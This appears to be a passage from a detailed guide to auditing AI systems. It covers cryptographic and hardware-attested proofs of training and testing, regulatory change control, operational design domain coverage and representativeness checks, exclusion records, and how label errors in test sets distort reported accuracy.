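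*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) leaves the training steps out of its proof. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset that includes the root hash. The model provider uses this signed description to compute a short fingerprint of how fine-tuning changed the weights, and proves that it computed the fingerprint correctly. The paper presents this as a guarantee that the model learned from the authorised data.

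That claim goes too far, because the equations in the proof would hold for any weights. A company that holds the signed dataset but trains on another one could still compute a valid fingerprint. The paper's formal definition of a forgery doesn't cover this case, because it includes only datasets that the authority never signed. An auditor can use the method to confirm which signed dataset a company claims to have used, but needs other evidence that the company trained on it. Namazi and colleagues suggest adding a system such as Kaizen to prove the training.

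Commitments can also help auditors answer questions that come up later. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors request a calculation on the committed data and get the answer with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could find out how many patient numbers are on both the training and the test list without seeing either list.

### Proving which model took the test

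For test results, special hardware offers a cheaper kind of evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The hardware can also sign a hash of the software it has loaded, with a secret key that outsiders can't extract. This signed statement is an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to run a test in which the developer doesn't reveal the model and the auditor doesn't reveal the questions:

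1. The sealed environment starts from published software, and both sides check the attestation.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and test data.
3. The environment runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the environment publishes it in a public log.

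Users can later get an attestation that the model answering them is the one that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such an attestation in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

The auditor still has to trust the hardware vendor, and researchers have found several ways to attack this kind of hardware. Repeating the audit on hardware from several vendors makes the result harder to forge, but it also makes the model and the test data easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one of the systems.

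| | Akgül and colleagues | Namazi and colleagues | Schnabl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method proves | The published plan and the committed examples produced the fine-tuned model | The company holds a signed dataset and has linked its weight changes to it | This test, on this model, gave this result |
| What an auditor must trust | The cryptography, the original model, and the entries on source and licence | The cryptography, the signing authority, and the company's word that it trained on the dataset | The hardware vendor (Amazon Web Services in the prototype) |
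| Largest model tried | The paper does not name the original model | Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion weights | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight |
| Reported cost | 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step, or two to four days for 10,000 steps in sequence; 0.2 seconds to check the final proof | 1.5 or 122 seconds to prove; 1.1 or 1.5 seconds to check | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |

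Some of these time and cost figures are doubtful. Namazi and colleagues give 1.5 seconds in one table and 122 seconds in another. They also report the same three proving times, to the hundredth of a millisecond, for models with 8, 16 and 32 layers and for one, two and three datasets, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. The text of *Attestable Audits* puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices it lists imply 48 times. The lower figure compares a GPU with an ordinary processor without the protection.

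Another problem is that Schnabl and colleagues' signed score is for a compressed model, while a developer may sell the uncompressed one. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge and the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU, though differences in the test set-up may explain part of the gap.

Newer hardware should help. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to cut the extra cost to about five times, but in 2025 the protection didn't extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that it does on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this kind of hardware in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

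### Changes that end a finding

An audit finding applies to the files that the auditor examined. Mbodji and colleagues tie each of their certificates to the root hash of one version of a dataset, so a new version starts without a certificate. This is a safe rule, but a strict one, since correcting a single typing error would void the certificate. How much an auditor really has to redo depends on the change:

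- If someone corrects labels in the test data, the auditor has to recount the score. The hash tree shows which scans changed, and findings about the others stand.
- If the company moves the alarm threshold, the sensitivity and the false alarm rate both change. The auditor can recalculate them without running the program again if the company kept the program's raw scores.
- If the company retrains the model, all findings about its performance lapse, even if the new training data are better. Findings about where the test scans came from survive.
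- If the company compresses the model to run on cheaper hardware, its answers may change. EASA asks developers to document every such step and assess its effect.
- If a hospital's scanner gets new software, the program may receive different images although every hash at the company still matches.

A model that keeps learning while in use would continually make audit findings out of date, and EASA doesn't currently accept such systems. EASA also warns that developers who improve a model after a disappointing test may need new test data.

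Attestation can show whether the audited version of a model is still in use when the model runs on someone else's computers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a service on Microsoft's Azure cloud whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (its standing instructions). The prompt belongs on the list because a new one can change a language model's answers even if its weights stay the same.

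Applying to the FDA separately for each update to a medical device would be slow, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing each one, and an assessment of their effect on safety and effectiveness.

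Under the plan, each new version still needs its own score. The chest-scan company's plan might allow it to retrain the program once a year on scans from more hospitals, provided that each release finds at least 93% of the collapses in a fresh test set. The result of 285 out of 300 would still be true of release 2.1, but it wouldn't show whether release 2.2 meets the 93% minimum. If the company also wanted the program to flag broken ribs, which the plan doesn't mention, it would have to go back to the FDA's ordinary process for modified devices.

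## Whether the data cover the conditions of use

To judge whether a test result applies to the hospital that wants to buy the program, an auditor first needs a written statement of the conditions in which the program should work. Tracing every chest scan to the hospital it came from isn't enough, because the buyer may have different patients or scanners.

### The operational design domain

Engineers call these stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD) of a system or its AI component. The term comes from automated driving, where an ODD might be "motorways, in daylight, without snow". For the chest-scan program it might be "adults and children in emergency departments, scanned on fixed or portable machines".

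In aviation, EASA expects an ODD to list operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and how they depend on each other. For example, the lowest acceptable visibility for a camera system that finds the runway during landing might depend on the distance to the runway.

EASA also separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of the AI model inside it. The model's ODD needs parameters that a pilot wouldn't mention, such as image brightness or blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's. For example, the aircraft might fly in rain that the model can't handle, in which case the auditor should ask what takes over from the model.

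A dataset is complete if it covers every part of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. It is representative if those conditions occur in the data in proportions similar to those met in use.

### Complete or representative

A dataset can have either property without the other. The table shows two invented test sets for a hospital, each with 1,000 scans of collapsed lungs. The second column gives the hospital's own proportions.

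| Type of scan | Share at the hospital | Share the program finds | Test set A | Test set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, fixed scanner | 75% | 96% | 250 | 750 |
| Adult, portable scanner | 20% | 80% | 250 | 200 |
| Child, fixed scanner | 4.9% | 90% | 250 | 50 |
| Child, portable scanner | 0.1% | 60% | 250 | 0 |

Test set A is complete but not representative. The program finds 815 of its 1,000 collapses, or 81.5%, which is too low an estimate for this hospital because half the scans in the set come from portable machines. The auditor can correct the estimate by weighting the four results by the hospital's proportions, which gives 92.5%.

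Test set B is representative to within a tenth of a percentage point, but it is not complete. The program finds 925 of the set's 1,000 collapses, and this 92.5% is right without correction. But the set has no results for children on portable scanners, so it doesn't show that the program misses 40% of collapses in that group, and weighting can't fix this.

Developers often collect whatever data arrive over a few months, which tends to produce a test set like B. An auditor who checks only the proportions would approve such a test set.

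### From the intended function to data requirements

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, in its March 2024 version (Issue 2), describes how developers get from the purpose of a system to requirements for its data. For the runway camera, the steps might look like this, with invented figures:

1. The developer describes what the system is for and where it will operate: it shows pilots the runway during the last 5 km of a daylight approach.
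2. The developer lists the ODD parameters of the model and traces them to that description where possible. Distance, visibility and the height of the sun come from the description, while brightness and blur come from the camera.
3. The developer writes data quality requirements, such as "at least 50 images for every combination of distance, light level and runway surface". These also have to cover the data's origin, labelling, accuracy and resolution, protection against corruption, and the separation of the test data.
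4. Experts on the aircraft system and on the model review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.
5. The developer collects data that fit the ODD and checks them against the requirements at each stage of processing.

If the data don't cover the conditions of use, EASA lets developers alter existing images, for example by rotating them, or add synthetic ones. It prefers real data for the test set but accepts synthetic data where appropriate, such as for flight at the limits of what the aircraft can do.

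Auditors have to judge the ODD's list of parameters before they count anything, because a dataset can be complete relative to an ODD that omits a relevant condition such as snow. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) points out that EASA requires an ODD but gives developers no format or method for writing one. EASA also defines a complete dataset as one that covers the ODD "sufficiently" according to the developer's own requirements, so a developer with weak requirements can easily meet the definition. EASA (2026) suggests that other countries' aviation authorities ask, among other questions, what the system should not be used for. A developer who can't answer that probably hasn't thought much about the limits of the ODD.

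### Counting combinations

The most direct completeness check EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into bins, treat every combination of bins as a box, and count the data points in each box.

The number of boxes grows quickly. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The researchers divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins of 30 feet, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 bins of 200 feet per minute, and the time to closest approach into 60 bins of one second. That makes 100 × 32 × 32 × 60, or about 6.1 million boxes, before counting the system's previous advice to the pilot. The 1.97 million rows of data they had from earlier work could fill at most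 a third of those boxes.

Stefani and colleagues therefore removed the combinations that can't end in a collision. For example, if the closest approach is five seconds away, two aircraft that each climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a vertical gap of only about 530 feet, so a combination with a gap of 1,400 feet can be removed. Constraints of this kind cut the number of combinations by roughly 60%. The method then lists every remaining combination that has no data. Developers can simulate those situations and repeat the count until every combination has data.

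A list of empty boxes is very useful to an auditor, but the coverage percentage is easy to manipulate. With only two bins for each of the four parameters, there would be 16 boxes, and almost any dataset would fill them. An auditor should never accept a coverage figure without the bin sizes. The auditor should also check which boxes were removed, because removing an empty box by mistake raises the score. Stefani and colleagues keep every combination whose relevance is uncertain, which is safer.

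Even full coverage is weak evidence, because the method counts a box as covered if it contains a single data point. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that testing a situation once may not reveal a fault there.

### Comparing proportions

To check whether a dataset is representative, an auditor needs to know what proportions it should have. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose an order of preference for finding this target distribution: real-world data, then reference simulations, then physics-based assumptions, then expert judgement or existing standards. If none of these is available, the developer marks the parameter as undefined. The developer also records where each target came from, so an auditor can see which targets are measurements and which are guesses.

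The next step is to measure how far the data differ from the target. EASA mentions the chi-squared test, among others, but Stefani and colleagues found it unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose half of all flights should be at night, and 51% of those in the dataset are. With 100 flights, the chi-squared value is 0.04, far below the usual limit of 3.84, so the data pass. With a million flights, the value is 400, and the data fail. The test detects whether there is any difference, however small, and in a large enough dataset there nearly always is one.

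The researchers prefer measures of the size of the difference, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of bin x, and Q(x) is its share in the data. D is zero if all the shares match. For the 51% example, D is about 0.0002 regardless of the number of flights. Stefani and colleagues suggest calling values below 0.05 "excellent", values from 0.05 to 0.15 "good", and values of 0.5 or more a failure. They chose these limits themselves because EASA doesn't set any.

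A dataset can score well on this measure even if it has no examples of a rare condition, such as ice on the sensor. An empty bin would make D infinite, so the researchers give such bins a share of one in a million. If a dataset lacks a condition that occurs on 1% of flights but is otherwise perfect, its D is about 0.08, which counts as "good". If the missing condition occurs on one flight in a thousand, D is about 0.006, or "excellent".

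The method is also limited because it compares one parameter at a time. If 30% of landings should be at night and 20% in rain, a dataset can match both figures without containing a single landing on a rainy night. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to the completeness check, so an auditor needs the results of both the comparison and that check.

EASA recommends that developers set the requirements for choosing and verifying a technique before they apply it, to avoid justifying the result afterwards. This matters because reasonable measures can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

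### Images and the limits of lists

These checks work well for altitude or time of day. They are much harder to apply to images, and EASA itself raises the objection that it is impossible to codify every background an image could show. For example, a runway might lie next to a lake, a solar farm or a car park with white lines.

EASA therefore suggests techniques that work on the images or on features computed from them:

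- Principal component analysis compresses each image into two or three numbers, so that people can plot the whole dataset and look for gaps and clusters.
- Entropy measures how varied or complex the data are. It can reveal complex regions that probably have too few examples.
- Similarity analysis compares two datasets sample by sample, for example to see whether the test images resemble the training images.
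- A distribution discriminator estimates the probability that a dataset comes from the intended domain. The estimate has to be high for data from inside the domain and low for data from outside it.

The discriminator is EASA's most interesting answer to its own objection, because nobody has to list the backgrounds. It also doesn't need labelled images, so checking it takes little work. But someone still has to choose the outside examples. A discriminator that correctly rejects images of deserts and city streets might accept an image of a snow-covered runway because nobody thought to test it on one.

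The other techniques also have limitations. EASA expects the points in a principal component plot to fill it evenly, but points from a representative dataset would cluster, since most landings happen in ordinary conditions. If the training and test images come from the same ten airports, they will be similar and have the same gaps.

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, which tried such methods on real tasks. The consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* covers drone collision avoidance, detecting aircraft damage in photographs, and transcribing air traffic control. The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and no method it tested could isolate even a few of them. Most of the tools were not designed to measure these properties directly, and the tests on speech data gave no useful results. The team still found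 many of the methods helpful, but concluded that none was enough alone and all needed expert analysis. It recommends using the ODD to plan the data, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what the plan missed. If a runway detector keeps failing at coastal airports, for example, the developer probably needs more images of coasts.

EASA has names for the unusual data points that an auditor should ask about. The examples below are for the runway camera.

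| Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | A rare value of one parameter | A very low sun |
| Corner case | Rare values of at least two parameters together | A very low sun and strong vibration |
| Outlier | A value outside the range of at least one parameter | Thicker fog than the ODD allows |
| Inlier | A wrong value that happens to lie within the range | A distance in feet that someone entered as metres |
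| Novelty | A case inside every listed range that would be outside if the ODD had a parameter it lacks | Unfamiliar runway markings, when the ODD doesn't mention markings |

Comparing data with the ODD cannot, by definition, reveal a novelty, so EASA also wants the system to monitor its inputs in flight and detect those unlike the data it was trained for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check conditions such as the vehicle's state from monitors that check the input data themselves, and notes that the boundaries they check don't always coincide. The weather might be well within limits while a drop of water on the lens produces an image the model can't interpret. A weather monitor would miss this, so an auditor should ask which kind of monitor the system has.

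### Where the aviation rules stand

Issue 2 is guidance, and EASA has since started to turn it into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers data-driven systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal is supposed to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

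In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. The draft adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent. Reinforcement learning changes how auditors can check coverage, because the model learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, so there may be no fixed set of training examples to count. An auditor would have to find out which situations the simulator produced and how often.

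The industry standard that should supply the detailed methods is late as well. The European body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing it under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) describes its W-shaped life cycle, which adds a step for checking that the model on the aircraft behaves like the one the developers trained. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The companion reports with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027.

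Regulators limit how much can depend on these methods. Under Issue 2, EASA initially accepts no machine learning in components at the two highest levels of criticality, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case, and an early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore the advice. Without waiting for a standard, the FAA asked for much the same basic evidence, requiring Collins to describe the network's ODD and how the company collected the training data.

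### Starting from the hazards

EASA's route starts mainly from the operating conditions, although the developer must also write down safety requirements. Another route starts from the accidents the system could cause. Two well-known examples of this second route are ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, and AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning that University of York researchers published in 2021.

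With AMLAS, developers derive safety requirements for the model from the hazards of the whole system, then use those requirements to derive requirements for the data. Suppose the hazard is that a car hits someone on a pedestrian crossing. The model must then detect people near crossings from far enough away for the car to stop. The data must therefore include people at that distance, people in wheelchairs, and people half hidden behind parked vans. AMLAS asks developers to justify the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data, and the justification becomes part of the safety case. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly derives dataset requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements. It also calls for developers to analyze how a gap or error in the dataset could lead to an unsafe output.

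Deriving data requirements from hazards directs effort to the cases where a mistake would hurt someone. A plain count of combinations gives an empty motorway the same weight as a child behind a van. But developers can derive requirements only from hazards they have thought of, whereas a systematic count can reveal a combination that nobody had considered dangerous. An auditor should ask for both the list of hazards and the list of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and compare them. If a hazard involves a condition that isn't in the ODD, such as a person lying on the road, one of the lists is wrong.

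### Exclusion records

These checks examine only the data the developer has. An auditor also needs to know what the developer never collected and what someone removed, because cases are often missing for reasons related to danger.

In drug development, for example, companies train models on past test results to predict whether a new compound will be toxic. But chemists dropped many suspicious compounds before anyone tested them, so the models have few or no results for such compounds. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, warn that generative AI is now proposing similar compounds. The lack of recorded failures among these compounds may only mean that nobody tested them.

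They distinguish three error rates. R_obs is the model's error rate on compounds with results on file. R_H is its rate on all the compounds that chemists proposed in the past, including those they dropped, and R_G is its rate on the compounds it will assess in future. Developers measure R_obs, but patients depend on R_G. The gap between them has two parts:

R_G − R_obs = (R_G − R_H) + (R_H − R_obs)

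The first part comes from changes in the compounds and how people will use them, and the second from past selection. The equation doesn't give the size of either part. If a type of compound had no chance of being tested, reweighting the old results can't recover its error rate, just as it couldn't fill in the missing row in test set B.

Dunn and Beltran propose a review called REGARD that includes an audit of each stage of selection. The auditor counts how many candidates entered and left the stage, and links each exclusion to a dated rule or finding. The record needs to separate exclusions made for safety from those made for other reasons, such as a failed synthesis or a commercial decision. It should also distinguish results that never existed from those that exist but outsiders can't see, since the auditor can ask for the hidden ones.

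An auditor can use such a record to see where no data support the model's score. The record doesn't prove that the excluded compounds were dangerous, since some chemists were probably too cautious and some old rules may be obsolete. REGARD is so far a proposal, illustrated with liver damage and dangerous heart rhythms.

They also point out that the old selection protected people, because a suspicious compound that chemists dropped could never reach a patient. If a company stops this selection and relies on the model, it loses that safeguard. The model's score would stay the same, because the test never checked whether the model could replace the chemists' selection.

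### The portable scanners

The company's record for the chest-scan test lists portable scanners as a known gap, with no scans from them in the data. Suppose the auditor reads the scanner type stored in each image file and finds that 12 of the 300 positive scans did come from portable scanners. The program found 8 of those 12 (67%) and 277 of the other 288 (96%).

The overall 95% is therefore right only for a hospital where about 4% of collapses appear on portable scans, as in the test. With the same two rates, the overall figure falls to about 90% if that share is 20%, and to about 84% if it is 40%. These estimates are rough because, with only 12 scans, the true rate for portable machines could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. The test set would still pass a completeness check that requires one scan per box.

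The excluded scans could make the result for portable scans worse. Staff removed 41 scans as unreadable, and portable scans are more often blurred because the patients are lying in bed and may be unable to hold still. Suppose 26 of the 41 came from portable machines and six of those showed a collapse. The program's rate for portable scans would then be between 8 of 18 (44%) and 14 of 18 (78%), depending on how many of the six it would have found. The auditor can run the program on the excluded scans to get the actual figure if the company kept the files, but can report only the range if it deleted them.

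Leaving out unreadable scans is fair only if radiographers at the buyer's hospital also catch and repeat them before the program sees them.

The auditor should also ask whether the hospitals left any scans out of what they sent the company. For example, one of the four hospitals might store its intensive care scans in a separate archive and have exported only the main one. The hospital's count for March would still match the company's, but both would omit the patients most likely to need a portable scanner.

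The company could respond by collecting a few hundred more portable scans with collapses, or by limiting the ODD to fixed machines. Limiting the ODD is legitimate, but an auditor should be suspicious of a developer who removes one condition after another until the score looks good. The limit also has to work in practice. A sentence in the manual won't stop a busy night shift from sending portable scans to the program, but the program could read the machine type from the file and reject them. The auditor can test this by submitting a portable scan.

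## Whether the labels are right

When the chest-scan program fails to flag a scan that the radiologists labelled as a collapsed lung, the company counts a miss, even if the radiologists mislabelled the scan. An auditor therefore has to find out how the company produced its labels and how many are probably wrong.

The reference standard, or ground truth, is the procedure that determines the correct answer. The FDA's draft guidance describes it as the "best available representative truth", which means it may still be wrong. The agency asks manufacturers what information clinicians had when they decided on the correct answer, how often clinicians contradict each other or their own earlier readings, and how the company will correct wrong labels. EASA expects developers to write and review instructions for annotators, and to set quality requirements for any outside labelling firm.

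The FDA also wants to know what happened to unclear cases, because leaving them out makes a test easier. In the chest-scan test, a third radiologist settled 52 disagreements. Suppose 30 of those scans were judged positive and the program missed 10 of them. If the company had dropped the disputed scans, it would have reported that the program found 265 of 270 collapses (98%) instead of 285 of 300 (95%).

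### Where the correct answer comes from

The strongest labels usually come from a later test or outcome. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, a study of growths on the surface of the eye, took its correct answers from pathologists' reports on tissue samples. Three eye specialists recorded their own opinions before anyone linked the reports to the cases. An auditor can ask for the original reports and should also ask which patients had a biopsy. Doctors rarely biopsy growths that look harmless, so a test on biopsied patients leaves out tumours that doctors mistook for harmless growths. For a collapsed lung, the nearest equivalent would be a more detailed CT scan soon afterwards. The absence of later treatment would be weaker evidence that the lung had not collapsed, because a small collapse can heal unnoticed.

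Where no such test exists, developers often use a panel of experts. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a panel that an auditor could check. Five emergency specialists, each with at least ten years' experience after certification, read the ECGs without seeing the AI's output or the patients' outcomes. Each ECG received the label that at least three of them chose. A cardiologist settled the cases with no majority and re-read a random sample of those the majority had labeled negative.

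In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions*, five clinicians, each with more than 20 years' experience, discussed 110 images until they all agreed. Nobody kept their individual ratings, so an auditor can't tell whether they agreed at once or one of them persuaded the other four.

The three specialists in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* recorded separate assessments, but they could see the AI's output while making them. The researchers disclosed this and told the specialists to search all the images for lesions the AI had missed. People tend to accept a suggestion when they are unsure, which could still bias the labels. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this tendency by asking annotators to classify objects with and without a suggested answer. The bias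 was clear for some everyday objects and weak or absent for one set of road scenes. An auditor can run the same comparison on a few dozen cases, with new readers who don't see the AI's output.

Some developers rely on a single annotator. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) examined the published evidence for 36 approved products that analyse eye images. One person had labelled 17% of the 167 accuracy datasets, two people 26%, and three or more 25%. The studies didn't give the number of annotators for the rest, nearly a third. An auditor can't measure agreement when there is only one annotator, but can slip in cases with known answers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) did this with a volunteer who was checking image labels. The volunteer was right on 86% of these control cases, never rejected a correct label, and overlooked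 4 of the 14 wrong ones.

Another model can produce the labels, which saves expensive expert time. The auditor then needs to know that model's name, version and instructions, whether it is related to the model under test, and how often its labels match those of experts who label the data without seeing the model's answers.

### What agreement between annotators shows

Two radiologists who both label nearly every scan "clear" will agree most of the time even if neither looks carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

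κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two chest-scan radiologists disagreed on 52 of 1,200 scans and agreed on the other 95.7%. If each marked 300 scans as positive, chance alone would produce 62.5% agreement (0.25² + 0.75²), and kappa would be 0.88. If collapses were rarer and each radiologist marked only 36 scans as positive, 52 disagreements would still mean 95.7% agreement, but the two would have only 10 positive scans in common, and kappa would be 0.26. An auditor should therefore ask for the full table of who marked what, as well as the percentage.

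In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set of medical reasoning, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. But the physicians started from error labels that a system had proposed, and changed them only when they saw a reason to. Some of their agreement may come from this shared starting point, which kappa doesn't correct for.

Low agreement can mean that a question has no single right answer. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether treatment choices promoted or violated particular values, and pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. More careful annotators might not agree much more often. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, because two radiologists with the same training may overlook the same small lung collapse.

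### How label errors limit a test

Suppose a program is wrong in a share e of cases, the labels are wrong in a share l, and the two kinds of error are independent. If there are only two possible answers, the program and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong. The program is wrong and the label right in e(1 − l) of cases, and the reverse is true in l(1 − e), so

measured error = e(1 − l) + l(1 − e)

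If a program is wrong in 0.1% of cases and the labels are wrong in 1%, the measured error rate is about 1.1%, and about nine in ten of the apparent errors are label errors. The measured rate would be about 1.2% for a program that made twice as many mistakes and 1.0% for a perfect one, so the test could hardly distinguish the three programs.

An auditor who knows l can solve the equation for the true error:

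e = (measured error − l) / (1 − 2l)

This only works if the auditor knows the label error rate, l, very precisely. If the measured error is 1.1%, the program would err in 0.2% of cases if l were 0.9%, but never if l were 1.1%. To estimate l to within 0.1 percentage points, experts would have to re-check about 38,000 labels.

Errors are often not independent, because a blurred scan can mislead both the program and the radiologists. If b is the share of cases in which both are wrong, the general formula is

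measured error = e + l − 2b

Suppose the program and the labels are each wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the measured error is 9.5%. If they are wrong in exactly the same cases, the measured error is zero, even though the program is still wrong in 5% of cases. This could happen if the labels came from a similar model, or if the program learned from the same radiologists who labelled the test cases.

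MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 helped produce its labels by extracting values from the notes, and scripts then did the arithmetic. In one case GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the 1,047 test answers and usually accepted a new label if at least four agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. Their answers agreed with 37 of the new labels and 10 of the old ones.

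The physicians' check supports the new labels overall. Some of the 27% are probably correct, but there may be more errors among the 160 cases that the copies of Gemini couldn't settle. Four leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower on the old labels than on the new ones. Part of that gap could be undeserved credit, since a model that misreads a scoring rule the same way Gemini does would match Gemini's wrong label. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that voting among copies of one model can't catch a mistake they all make.

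### Correcting the chest-scan labels

Suppose the auditor of the chest-scan program has new radiologists re-read all 1,200 scans, using CT scans where they exist. The radiologists find no collapse in nine scans labeled positive, including six of the 15 that the program was counted as missing. They also find a collapse in ten scans labeled negative, two of which the program had flagged. The table shows how the result depends on which labels the auditor checks.

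| Labels checked | Collapses | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 285 | 95.0% |
| The 300 positive labels | 291 | 282 | 96.9% |
| All 1,200 labels | 301 | 284 | 94.4% |
| Only those that differ from the program's output | 296 | 287 | 97.0% |

Checking only the positive labels raises the score, because it removes six of the program's supposed misses and only three of its supposed successes. The complete check lowers the score, because the program also missed eight of the ten newly found collapses.

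The last row is the most worrying. An auditor who re-reads only the disagreements can correct the labels only in the program's favour. This would do little harm if the errors were independent, because the program and the label would rarely both be wrong. In this example, the program is also wrong on 11 of the 19 mislabelled scans, whereas an auditor would expect about one if the errors were independent and the program's overall error rate were about 6%.

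It is common to recheck only the labels that look suspect. Ong and colleagues found that some studies of eye devices settled only the cases where the device and the human grader disagreed. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, reviewed only test questions that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests whether models can tell a word's meanings apart, models flagged suspect labels and people decided on them by a two-thirds vote. The paper suggests also checking a random sample of unflagged labels to estimate how many errors remain, which would largely solve the problem.

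Guo measured how much scores depend on the way corrected labels are used, on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. When Guo accepted either the original or the corrected label, the best model's score on one half of the set rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only the corrected label, on the images that had one, the score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because the model gained credit for 26% of its apparent errors but lost it for 13% of its apparent successes.

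### How many labels are wrong in practice

Much of the early evidence comes from photographs of everyday objects. In 2021, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used test sets. The researchers used an algorithm to find suspect labels and had people check them, so the figure leaves out errors the algorithm missed.

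Two other teams, one in 2020 and one in 2026, re-labelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the best known of these collections. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to one team's labels and 15.7% according to the other's. Guo reports that for 14% of images the two teams disagree about whether the original label is right, so the error rate depends on who does the checking. Of the images that all 66 of Guo's main classifiers got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. An auditor who has time to check only a few labels will therefore find many errors by checking a model's failures, but can't estimate the overall error rate from them.

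In road scenes, the main problem is missing labels. Penquitt and colleagues had experts look for every visible object in two well-known collections and found that the original annotators had left out 41.5% in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure includes regions that its annotators had deliberately marked as "don't care", and many of the missing objects are small or partly hidden. Missing objects that are larger and that annotators could identify with confidence amount to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Even these omissions are a problem for a safety test, because a detector that misses an unlabelled pedestrian is not penalised, while one that finds the pedestrian is scored as raising a false alarm. An auditor cannot find these omissions by checking only the existing labels.

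Test sets for language models have errors too. *Jais 3* cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, contain errors. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,308 questions (5.1%) from seven test sets were labeled with wrong answers, although language models, not people, verified the corrections. The rate ranged from 0.1% to 13.4% across the sets and was highest in one whose answers can go out of date.

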